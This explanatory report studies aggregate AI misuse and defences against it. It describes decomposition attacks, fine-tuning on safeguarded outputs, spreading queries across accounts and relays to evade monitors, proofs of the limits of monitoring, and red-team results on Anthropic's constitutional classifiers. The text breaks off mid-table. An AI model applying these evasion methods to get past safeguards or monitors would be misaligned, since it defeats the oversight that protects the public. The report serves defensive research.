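# Defending against AI misuse that appears only when harmless answers are combined

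## What aggregate misuse is and which safeguards it escapes

Aggregate misuse combines many answers, each harmless on its own, to cause harm. Most safeguards on AI models miss it because they judge one request and one answer at a time. Statisticians met the same problem in databases long before chatbots existed.

Suppose a firm of ten people forbids anyone to disclose a salary but allows averages. An analyst asks for the average salary of all ten and gets €52,000. The analyst then asks for the average of everyone except the newest employee and gets €50,000. Ten salaries that average €52,000 add up to €520,000, and nine that average €50,000 add up to €450,000. The newest employee therefore earns €70,000, and neither answer broke the rule. In general, if $m_n$ is the average for $n$ people and $m_{n-1}$ is the average with one person left out, that person's salary is

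$$x = n\,m_n - (n-1)\,m_{n-1}.$$

OpenDP's *Differencing*, a page in the manual of a software library for private statistics, runs this calculation on a file of Californian incomes and recovers one person's income exactly. The attacker in that version already knows the average for everyone else and needs only one answer from the database, so the database's owner would find only a single request for an average in the query log.

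Dwork observes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that the breach "arises from correct operation of the database", so tighter security would not prevent it. A ban on questions about small groups would also fail, since both questions concern nearly everybody. Dwork says that query auditing, which means judging each query in light of the earlier ones, falls short because the computation is infeasible and because a refusal can itself reveal information. An auditor who keeps a separate history for each login would also miss two analysts who ask one question each and then combine their answers.

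The parallel with AI models is close but imperfect. Arithmetic can show whether two averages reveal a salary, but whether fifty harmless answers add up to serious help with a harmful task depends on what the person already knows and what other tools they have.

### Two routes from harmless answers to harm

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training. The companies that develop the most capable models mostly keep these parameters on their own servers and sell access to the models. Every request passes through those servers, so the company can use a response classifier, a model that takes one exchange as input and outputs whether to block it.

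An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Researchers and small firms value that freedom, but it also lets whoever owns the computer decide which filters run on it, and the developer cannot recall the parameters after release. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the leading proprietary ones.

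Even that short lag explains why someone might use both kinds together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define a strong model as a guarded one that refuses direct harmful requests, and a weak unsafe model as one that complies but is much less capable. A harmful request therefore gets a refusal from the strong model and a poor answer from the weak one. But few harmful tasks are harmful in every part. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* separates the parts of a task that are benign but need a capable model from the parts that are simple but need a model that won't refuse. The strong model will do the difficult, benign parts, and the weak one can do the rest.

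A tutor may refuse to write a pupil's graded essay but agree to explain a chapter, discuss a metaphor or correct a paragraph. Suppose the pupil also has a friend who writes badly but will write anything. The pupil can collect the tutor's explanations and have the friend combine them into an essay, even though the tutor never gave an answer that a tutor should refuse to give.

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) described it under an older name, "mosaic prompts". *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) gives a stricter definition. The attacker's local model must be unable to do the task without help from the protected service, but able to split it into more than one request. Each request must be one that a classifier should allow if it arrived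 alone, with no history. The answers must be enough to complete the task when combined, but no single one may be enough. Formally, a task $h$ requires a set of operations $I_h$, and the attack succeeds once the attacker's collected answers cover all of $I_h$.

Someone can have all the pieces without having a working result, and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* scores the two separately. It counts an attack as a "realized success" only if every answer passes its own tests and the assembled whole passes a final check.

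These conditions rule out tasks for which the attacker never needed the service. They also rule out requests that a better classifier could have stopped, which separates aggregate misuse from jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model gives an answer its safeguards should have prevented. The developer can find that answer afterward and train a classifier to block others like it. In a decomposition attack, each answer is harmless on its own, so the developer has no bad answer to find. The developer could still refuse the harmless pieces, but nearly everyone who asks for them has an ordinary reason.

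The other route is through training. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the same style. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. A developer collects a capable model's answers to many prompts, then trains a second model to answer in much the same way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and notes that leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor who distils someone else's model uses the same technique but may break the terms of service.

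In an elicitation attack, the attacker uses this kind of training to make an open-weight model better at a harmful task, with a safeguarded model's harmless answers as the training data. The attack relies on skill carrying over from harmless examples to harmful ones, and how far it does must be tested by experiment. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, stress that, unlike in decomposition, the attacker needs only the open-weight model once training is over. In the school example, the friend studies a thousand of the tutor's explanations of other books, becomes a decent writer, and writes the essay without the tutor ever hearing of it.

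Late discovery therefore helps a defender less against an elicitation attack than against decomposition. An attacker who relies on decomposition has to send new requests for each new task, so the provider gets another chance to notice each time, and closing the account interrupts the work. In an elicitation attack, the provider can notice only while the attacker is collecting answers, and closing accounts afterward does not undo the training. However, a training set usually takes far more answers than a single task does, so there is more traffic to notice during collection.

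### Who can see what

Safeguards differ in how much they check at once. The table lists the units a safeguard can check, from smallest to largest.

| Unit | Who can see it | Matching safeguard | What slips past |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | The company running the model | Response classifier | A task spread over several exchanges |
| One conversation | The same company | A monitor that reads the whole conversation | Requests in separate conversations |
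| One account | The same company, if it keeps a history under a stable identifier | Stateful monitor | Requests from a second account |
| Many accounts | The same company, for traffic it can observe | Cross-account monitor | Answers from other companies' models, and work on the attacker's own computer |
| The whole collected dataset | The person who collects it | None that the company can run on its own | – |

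A stateful monitor stores earlier requests and uses them to assess new ones. It is the AI counterpart of the query auditor and has the same weakness. Brown and colleagues (2025) state that the defender must be able to track a user's activity under a stable account or identifier. But one person can open several accounts, and a reseller can send many customers' requests through one. Anthropic also describes proxy services that mix distillation traffic with unrelated requests. A monitor that analyzes the history of such an account treats several people's work as one person's.

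Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, argue that standard monitors miss misuse spread across accounts, however well developers tune them, because they are designed to score one context at a time and the evidence is in several. A cross-account monitor is a stateful monitor that compares requests from different accounts. It has to find campaigns, which are coordinated efforts by one actor, often through many accounts.

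The easiest way to detect an actor who spreads queries across accounts is linkage, which is evidence that the accounts belong to the same actor, such as shared payment details or network addresses. A careful actor can remove much of that evidence. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) considers the case where linkage has failed. The provider still has every account's queries, but their content is the only remaining clue. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because innocent users' queries can look coordinated too. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts send near-identical prompts from several accounts. Khilar notes that a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks like a distiller.

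Customers can reach Anthropic's models through its own API (the interface by which programs send requests) or through other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic reports networks of fraudulent accounts that spread their traffic across both, so even monitoring every account on one platform would not reveal the whole campaign.

The finished dataset is even harder for a provider to inspect. A provider that keeps logs knows which answers it gave, but not which ones the collector kept, what the collector added from textbooks or another company's model, or what happened next, because the dataset is assembled on someone else's computer. The owner of the salary database likewise could not tell that an attacker already had one of the two averages. Even a copy of the dataset would not show what its user intended, because every item in it would be harmless and the same collection might be used to train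 a legitimate tool.

A safeguard's effect depends on when it acts as well as on the unit it examines. A monitor that runs before the model answers can withhold the answer. A reviewer who reads last month's logs can close the accounts, which helps somewhat against a continuing series of decomposed tasks but does very little once someone has downloaded a dataset.

### Recall, false positives and uplift

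Recall is the share of real misuse that a monitor catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate use that it wrongly flags. Judging how well a monitor works requires both numbers, since a monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall.

Because misuse is rare, even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm reviewers with false flags. If 100 of a million conversations are misuse, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. If every flag blocks a user, nearly all the blocked users have done nothing wrong.

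It also matters what researchers count, so rates from different studies can be compared only after checking their denominators. Brown and colleagues' 2026 paper on distributed attacks counts a campaign as caught when the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, and its false positive rate is the fraction of benign conversations that get a refusal. This definition of catching is generous, since a campaign stopped at its last step counts as much as one stopped at its first. The paper therefore also reports time to detection, the number of turns the attacker gets before the monitor flags a harmful one. Khilar counts by week. The monitor should fire in weeks that contain a campaign and in at most 1% of weeks that don't, which is about one false alarm in two years without a campaign. The same 1%, counted per conversation, produced the ten thousand wrong flags above.

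Uplift describes the harm side. It is how much better someone, or some model, does at a harmful task because of the help received. For a set of tasks $T$, Brown and colleagues write in the 2025 paper

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks completed accurately with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes alone. If the weak model manages 20 tasks in 100 by itself and 50 with help, the uplift is 30 percentage points. If it could already do all 100, the uplift is zero, however alarming the tasks sound.

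For elicitation attacks, Kaunismaa and colleagues use a relative measure, the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}.$$

Here $m$ is a score on the harmful task, $W$ is the weak model before fine-tuning, $F$ is the same model afterwards, and $S$ is the strong model. If $W$, $F$ and $S$ score 20, 35 and 70, fine-tuning has recovered 15 points of a 50-point gap, or 30%. The ratio doesn't show the size of the gap, so 30% of a wide gap can be a bigger change than 80% of a narrow one.

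Both measures depend on a baseline that changes over time. When a better open-weight model comes out, $r_{\text{weak}}$ rises, and the uplift that a safeguarded model can add on the same tasks tends to shrink. A provider could then report lower uplift even though its safeguards had not improved and the tasks had become easier for everyone.

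## Theoretical limits on filtering answers and detecting coordinated users

A provider can try to stop aggregate misuse by judging answers more strictly or by looking for accounts that work together. Researchers have proved limits on both approaches, but the proofs rest on assumptions that a provider can sometimes make false.

### Why approving each answer guarantees nothing

In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues modeled a filter as a function. The provider chooses a set $P$ of permitted texts. The filter returns any text in $P$ unchanged and replaces every other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal.

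Deciding what belongs in $P$ is easy if the rule concerns form, as with a list of banned words, but providers mostly care about meaning, which is much harder to check. For example, models often write computer programs, and Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, implies that no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour is of a forbidden kind. The theorem technically applies only to idealized machines with unlimited memory, as the paper acknowledges. A filter can also be useful without deciding every case, as antivirus software is.

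The paper's other impossibility proof allows for texts of limited length, so it comes closer to real systems. It assumes that a coded text is as harmful as the original if the reader has the key, that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the provider doesn't know which keys the user holds. Any innocent text might then be a forbidden one in code, so a filter that must stop every forbidden text, coded or plain, would have to block everything. $P$ must therefore contain either all texts or none.

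That standard is severe because it counts a text as forbidden if it could hide something harmful, however unlikely that is. A provider willing to accept some risk can instead estimate how likely that is. The provider can also read the request, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this proof doesn't cover filters that judge requests and answers together.

Their argument about recombination is harder to escape, because it applies even to a filter that never makes a mistake about a single text. They write a harmful text $w$ as

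$$w = S(\{e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n\}),$$

where $e_1$ to $e_n$ are permitted pieces and $S$ is the structure that joins them. The filter can confirm that each piece belongs to $P$. But a user can request the pieces in separate conversations and join them elsewhere, so the filter never has $S$ or the other pieces as input. A better classifier would only make the provider more certain that each piece was harmless.

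The 2023 argument rules out a guarantee, but it does not establish how large the danger is. A model that is allowed to print letters has not leaked every secret, because anyone who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text. The paper uses this example to show that the attacker must know $S$ and which pieces to request. How much the attacker gains depends on whether the difficult part of the task lies in the pieces or in the structure.

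A provider could still get a guarantee by restricting the model to a list of answers approved in advance and checking every combination of them. The model would become a large lookup table, and there would soon be too many combinations to check, since a list of 1,000 answers contains about eight trillion different sets of five. Glukhov and colleagues instead recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls that treat trusted and untrusted users differently and monitoring of what users do. Neither measure requires proving that a particular answer is safe.

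### Measuring what an attacker learns

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the attacker's gain. It distinguishes between two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden text, and most jailbreak tests score attacks as a success or failure on that basis. An inferential adversary wants to know the answer to a forbidden question and will use any permitted reply that makes the right answer seem more likely.

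Let $p_{\text{before}}$ be the attacker's confidence in the right answer at the start and $p_{\text{after}}$ the confidence after reading the model's replies. The leakage is

$$L = p_{\text{after}}\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the right answer now seems to the attacker. On its own, it would score a rise from 10% to 90% the same as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final confidence gives the first rise a score of $0.9 \times \ln 9 \approx 1.98$ and the second about 0.02, which seems right because an attacker at 0.9% still has almost no idea of the answer. If a question has several forbidden answers, the measure adds up the leakage for each. Confidence in a harmless conclusion adds nothing to the total.

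The researchers also tested the measure on 744 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark that stands in for hazardous knowledge. At least one safety filter had flagged each question as unsafe. A small model acted as the attacker and could send six requests to a much larger, filtered model. Splitting the questions into harmless-looking parts leaked more information than a well-known automated jailbreak and set off the filters less often on average.

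The result held when the larger model had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. That training had lowered the model's score on the full benchmark from 66.0% to 37.5%, though the researchers had not been able to search for the best training settings. A low rate of forbidden outputs is therefore a poor measure of how much an attacker can learn.

The test is limited because picking the right option from a list is very different from carrying out a harmful task, and because experts had not judged the questions to be explicitly dangerous knowledge. Splitting a question also failed often, either because the parts lacked the context needed to answer them or because the question asked for a single fact that could not be worked out from smaller parts.

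### How leakage adds up, and what it costs to limit it

By this measure, a defence is safe for $k$ answers if the expected leakage stays below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$ in the worst case:

$$\sup_{\text{beliefs in }\Phi,\;\text{any }k\text{ requests}} \bar{L}_k \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Here $\bar{L}_k$ is the leakage averaged over the replies that the guarded model might give to $k$ requests. The symbol $\sup$ means the largest value over all requests the attacker could pick and all starting beliefs in a set $\Phi$. This condition limits how much the attacker can learn from all the replies together, whereas a response classifier judges only whether a single reply is acceptable.

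Nobody could check every possible set of $k$ requests. Glukhov and colleagues therefore start from a defence that limits each single reply to $\varepsilon$ and work out what that implies for the total:

$$\bar{L}_k \;\le\; k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} R_j.$$

The term $R_j$ measures how much exchange $j$ depends on the earlier exchanges once the forbidden answer is fixed. If there is no such dependence, every $R_j$ is zero and leakage adds up, so twenty replies that each leak at most 0.05 leak at most 1.0 together. For an attacker who starts at 10% confidence, a leakage of 0.05 corresponds to a rise to about 14%, and a leakage of 1.0 to about 57%. Replies that each reveal very little could therefore together raise the attacker's confidence above 50%. The real gain may be smaller, because the bound is an upper limit.

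The $R_j$ terms can matter more than $k\varepsilon$. Suppose the secret is a yes or a no, and learning either counts as a leak. One reply reports a coin toss, and another reports whether the toss matches the secret. Neither reveals anything alone, so $\varepsilon$ and $k\varepsilon$ are both zero. Together they reveal the secret completely, leaking $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, all of it from the dependence between the replies. The salary database was similar, since neither average revealed the newest employee's pay but the two together did. Pieces of a task that someone has chosen to fit together are unlikely to be independent, so a limit on each reply's leakage may barely constrain the total.

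The paper's example of a defence that meets the per-reply limit borrows a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The guarded model gives its real reply with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something safe and empty, where

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{largest leakage from one reply}},\;1\right).$$

If one reply could leak up to 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, then $t$ is 10%, and nine requests in ten get an empty reply. If the provider wants twenty replies together to stay within 0.05, each may leak only 0.0025, even when the replies are independent, so $t$ drops to 0.5%, or one real reply in 200. Since an empty reply is useless to an ordinary customer, the service's usefulness falls to a fraction $t$ of its original level. A provider could limit the loss by using the mechanism only for a few sensitive subjects, but it would then have to identify the requests that involve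 them.

Other defences of this type also face a limit. Glukhov and colleagues prove that a harmless user's gain from one reply is at most $\varepsilon$ plus two amounts. One is how much of the user's question would remain unanswered even if the user knew the forbidden answer. The other is how much the attacker learns from the reply about permitted conclusions. When a student's question depends on the same facts as an attacker's, both amounts can be close to zero, in which case a defence strict enough to stop the attacker also prevents the student from learning much.

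These limits are hard to use in practice, mainly because calculating any of them requires a provider to specify the forbidden questions, the forbidden answers and the beliefs that attackers might start from. The paper is inspired by differential privacy, which adds noise to a database's answers so that no single person's record has much influence on them. Language-model providers have no unit to protect that is as clearly defined as a database record, so for now the framework is better suited to measuring leakage in tests than to running a service.

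### Limits on the number of answers

Because leakage grows with $k$, the provider could cap $k$. *Bits Leaked per Query* approaches the question from the attacker's side. If each reply reveals an amount of information $I$ about some fixed secret, the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{I}$$

replies to get the error down to $\eta$. With $I = 0.05$ and a 1% error, that is about 92 replies. A provider that doubled the amount revealed per reply would halve the number. The formula concerns a single property of the model or its instructions, and a harmful task with many steps has no such simple target.

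*OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control over use, has a similar cap for people who copy a model from its answers. To prevent copies with an error below $\eta$, except with probability $\delta$, the owner must keep the number of answers $N$ under

$$N < c\,\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\eta^2},$$

where $d$ measures the model's complexity and $c$ is a constant. Without a value for $c$ the formula gives no actual number, but it does show how the cap behaves. If a copy with twice the error would still satisfy the attacker, the safe number of answers drops to a quarter. The proposal also includes a proof that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorized queries.

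These formulas use the total number of answers that one attacker collects, but a provider can count only the answers that each account receives. An attacker with twenty accounts can collect twenty times the cap. A cap therefore limits attackers only to the extent that the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker.

### When legitimate groups behave like a campaign

Khilar proves how far that ability can go when queries are the only evidence. Suppose ordinary users sometimes form a group whose queries follow exactly the same statistical pattern as a campaign's, and that such a lookalike group is active in a fraction $\pi$ of ordinary weeks. A test that raises false alarms in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of ordinary weeks then detects the campaign with probability at most

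$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\pi = 10\%$, the ceiling is 10%. In 1,000 weeks without a campaign, the lookalike group is active in 100, and the test can raise at most ten false alarms. Even if all ten fall in weeks when the lookalike is active, the test fires in only 10% of those 100 weeks. A week with the campaign is statistically the same as a week with the lookalike, so the test fires in at most 10% of campaign weeks too.

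The provider can raise this ceiling by tolerating more false alarms, but not by using more computing power. At $\alpha = 5\%$ the ceiling is 50%, but the provider then has to expect a false alarm about every twenty weeks. If a lookalike is active every week, the ceiling falls to $\alpha$, and the provider can do no better than raising alarms at random. If lookalikes are active in less than a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks, the formula gives a figure above 100% and sets no limit.

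An exact match is a strong assumption, but a near match limits the defender almost as much. If no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between a campaign week and a lookalike week, the ceiling in the worked example rises only from 10% to 15%.

The proof also assumes that the lookalike appears independently of everything else that week. A defender may do better where this assumption fails. For example, students rush to finish homework in term time, when other users' queries also reflect the school year, so a campaign that imitated them in August would look out of place.

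Khilar concludes that a lasting defence needs a feature that differs between campaigns and legitimate groups. Payment records, network addresses and verified identities can supply one, because the theorem covers only tests that use queries. The hardest case is a relay, a service that forwards requests from real customers, so its queries may have the same pattern as ordinary traffic.

Detection is also difficult when a campaign only partly resembles innocent activity. A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group each week will always find one, even if every user is innocent. Khilar's "benign-coordination barrier" is the score that the highest-scoring innocent group exceeds in only a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks, and a campaign must score above it to be detected. If an average of $\nu$ innocent groups form each week and their scores are independent, the campaign must outscore all but about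 a fraction $\alpha/\nu$ of such groups. With twenty groups a week and $\alpha = 1\%$, that means all but one in 2,000. For one important score, however, the threshold in Khilar's data stayed flat as the number of users grew, which contradicts the independence assumption, so the formula is a rough guide at best.

The same trade-off affects stateful monitors, which track one account and look for similar queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, by Hooda and colleagues, derives upper bounds on how often a broad class of these monitors can detect an attack, and relates detection to false positives. A looser definition of "similar" catches more attackers but also flags more ordinary customers who send similar queries.

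### How long a small difference takes to detect

If a campaign differs even slightly from ordinary traffic, a patient monitor can detect it by accumulating evidence. Khilar applies a classical result by the statistician Abraham Wald. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of a monitor's weekly score without a campaign and $P_1$ its distribution with one. Their relative entropy is

$$D = \sum_x P_1(x)\,\ln\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)},$$

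and the best sequential test needs on average about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

weeks to detect the campaign. $D$ is the average evidence that one campaign week provides. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, in which case the wait never ends.

Take a monitor whose score each week is simply "high" or "normal". Suppose it is high in 10% of ordinary weeks and in 50% of campaign weeks. Then

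$$D = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.51.$$

With $\alpha = 1\%$, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 4.61, and detection takes about nine weeks. If a more discreet campaign produced a high score in only 20% of weeks, $D$ would fall to about 0.044 and detection would take about 104 weeks, or two years.

The test is a running total. In the discreet case, each high week adds $\ln(0.2/0.1) \approx 0.69$ and each normal week subtracts about 0.12. The total drifts upward during a campaign and downward otherwise. The provider raises the alarm when the total reaches 4.61.

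Here $\alpha$ limits the chance that the test ever raises a false alarm, which is much stricter than a limit on false alarms per week. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm each week would have about a 65% chance of at least one over those 104 weeks.

Nine weeks may be soon enough to interrupt someone who sends decomposed tasks all year, but someone collecting a training set for an elicitation attack might finish in three weeks. The formula also assumes that the campaign keeps going, that weeks are independent and that the provider knows both distributions.

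A provider may know $P_0$ fairly well from its logs but can hardly know $P_1$ before it encounters the campaign. If it is also unsure what ordinary weeks look like, the relevant $D$ is the smallest one between the campaign and any plausible ordinary pattern. Khilar describes an alternative that doesn't need $P_1$ and scores each week by its rank among past weeks. With 320 past observation windows to compare against, one week can then contribute at most about 2.24 in evidence, so even a blatant campaign needs about three weeks to reach 4.61.

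### Attackers who make their queries look ordinary

Khilar's ceiling depends on a legitimate group that happens to resemble the campaign. Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) shows that, for some simple models, an attacker can create such a resemblance deliberately. The paper is about model extraction, which means reconstructing a model from its answers, so it is closer to distillation than to decomposition.

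An observational defence, in this paper, tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. It is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches dishonest clients and prevents them from reconstructing the model. The main theorem covers models that can be computed by a reasonably small decision tree, which reaches each output through a series of simple tests on the input. If a widely used cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for these models can be sound while also meeting a basic form of completeness.

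The proof uses covert learning, a technique from cryptography that lets someone learn a function through queries that reveal nothing useful to an efficient observer. The attack works against every defence in the class, and the attacker can choose the queries without seeing earlier answers. A provider that blocked these queries would have to block honest clients too.

The assumption concerns the Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) puzzle. Someone hides a string of zeros and ones and gives out many clues about whether the sums of different sets of digits are odd or even. If every clue is true, ordinary algebra recovers the string quickly. If a random share of the clues are false, nobody has published a fast method for long strings. The theorem needs a strong version of this assumption, under which even algorithms given far more time than an efficient one would fail.

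*Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls the hardness of LPN a foundational assumption in cryptography, but no one has proved it. Such assumptions deserve some caution at present because in December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement does not mention LPN. If someone found a fast way to solve LPN, Karchmer's theorem would lose its support, but providers would still need to find a defence that works.

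The theorem concerns small decision trees, so it does not establish that someone could covertly copy a chatbot with plausible English questions. Monitors could also still catch careless attackers. In Khilar's experiments, a monitor restricted to queries detected simple campaigns in most weeks. Karchmer rules out a general proof of security for efficient defences that look only at queries. This result does not cover defences that check who the clients are, cap how many answers they receive or alter the answers.

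### Rare campaigns and false flags

When campaign accounts are rare, false positives overwhelm reviewers, as they did in the example of rare misuse among a million conversations, even if the false-positive rate is ten times lower. Suppose a service has one million accounts, of which 100 belong to a campaign. A monitor with 90% recall flags 90 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900 accounts. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flagged accounts, or about one in twelve, belong to the campaign.

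A provider that closed every flagged account would cut off eleven innocent customers for each campaign account it removed. Reviewing the flagged accounts instead, at fifteen minutes each, would take one person nearly seven weeks, and reading the harmless answers more carefully wouldn't settle most cases. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 innocent accounts.

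Adding a different kind of evidence can sharply increase the share of flags that are correct. Suppose half of the flagged campaign accounts share a payment detail with another flagged account, while only one in 200 of the flagged innocent accounts does. If the provider acts only on accounts with both signs, it is left with 45 campaign accounts and about five innocent ones, so nine flags in ten are correct. However, recall drops from 90% to 45%. The provider may later find some of the missed accounts by checking the rest for patterns seen in a few confirmed ones.

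This calculation treats the two signs as independent among innocent users, so it underestimates how often innocent users show both. A company whose staff share a credit card and run the same scripts would show both. An identity check could clear that company within minutes, using information that analyzing its queries would not provide.

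## Experiments on response classifiers and on training with harmless answers

Theory does not settle how well filters that check each answer separately work in practice, or how much an attacker can gain from the answers they allow. Researchers at Anthropic have published detailed tests of two generations of response classifiers. Kaunismaa and colleagues, most of whom also work at Anthropic, measured how much training on harmless answers improves open-weight models at hazardous chemistry.

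### The attack that the classifiers target

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They were concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, particularly with a non-expert who wants to carry out a long technical process. Such a person cannot check the model's answers and needs a correct, detailed one for almost every step, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be of little use.

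A simple model in the paper shows why partial protection can still matter. A process has $N$ steps, and all of them must succeed. A novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with an answer half as detailed. The researchers assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail for 60% of steps and half detail for the rest, which was roughly the record of their best tester. The chance of completing one step is then

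$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

Over ten steps, the chance of success falls from $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, to $0.77^{10}$, or about 7%. For a 50-step process, Sharma and colleagues put the reduction at about 100,000-fold. They offer these figures only as an illustration, since real novices can ask follow-up questions and recover from mistakes.

The model also assumes that every step requires an answer that the classifiers are meant to block. This assumption is false for aggregate misuse. If an attacker can cover a step with harmless answers, the chance of success at that step stays at 95%, because the classifiers have nothing to block.

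### From written rules to a trained filter

Each classifier starts as a set of plain-English rules, which the researchers call a constitution. The rules describe content to block, such as help with obtaining restricted chemicals, and content to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model that was not trained to refuse writes requests and answers to fit each rule. The researchers then create more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks, and they add ordinary requests collected from contractors. Finally, they fine-tune a language model on the whole set to separate harmful content from harmless content. When a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new training data without waiting for examples of real misuse.

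The list of permitted content improves security as well as convenience. Adding examples based on it made the classifiers over 40% more robust. A classifier blocks anything that scores above a threshold, which the researchers set so that the system refuses only a small, fixed share of harmless requests. If the classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, they have to set the threshold high, and more attacks get through.

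The first generation used two classifiers. An input classifier scored the request, and an output classifier scored the answer as the model wrote it, without access to the request. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off as soon as the estimate passed a threshold. During testing, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it appear that someone had found a universal jailbreak. A provider therefore has to test both the classifier and the software around it.

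### How well the first generation held up

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for a prototype. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get answers to ten harmful questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The testers knew how the system was designed and could resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed, so in some ways their task was easier than a real attacker's.

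None of the testers' 113 reports covered all ten questions. When the researchers pooled each person's best attempts and required full detail, the most successful tester had answers to six. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, which checked answers against a list of expected technical details. Some testers reworded a harmful question until it looked innocent, and others elicited very long answers that matched many items on the list. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

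The prototype was too strict to deploy because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team then trained a more selective version that covered only chemical weapons. This version blocked over 95% of machine-generated jailbreaks not in its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to generate answers by 23.7%.

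Human testers spent thousands of hours testing the prototype, but in that study they did not attack the later version, which had the low refusal rate. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. Anthropic also reports that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

### The second generation

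*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses of the original design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the request. Both methods exploited the use of separate classifiers for the request and the answer. The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

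This was more robust but took 50% more compute, so a small classifier first screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier never refuses exchanges itself, so it can flag far too many without bothering users.

The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

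$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b).$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model already computes $a$, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about eight billion. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not cut off a harmless answer. About 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage, where the system combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. This works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

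Cunningham and colleagues had human testers attack each design, and counted an attack as a serious flaw if it got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The costs in the table are relative to those of the first-generation classifiers.

| Design | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
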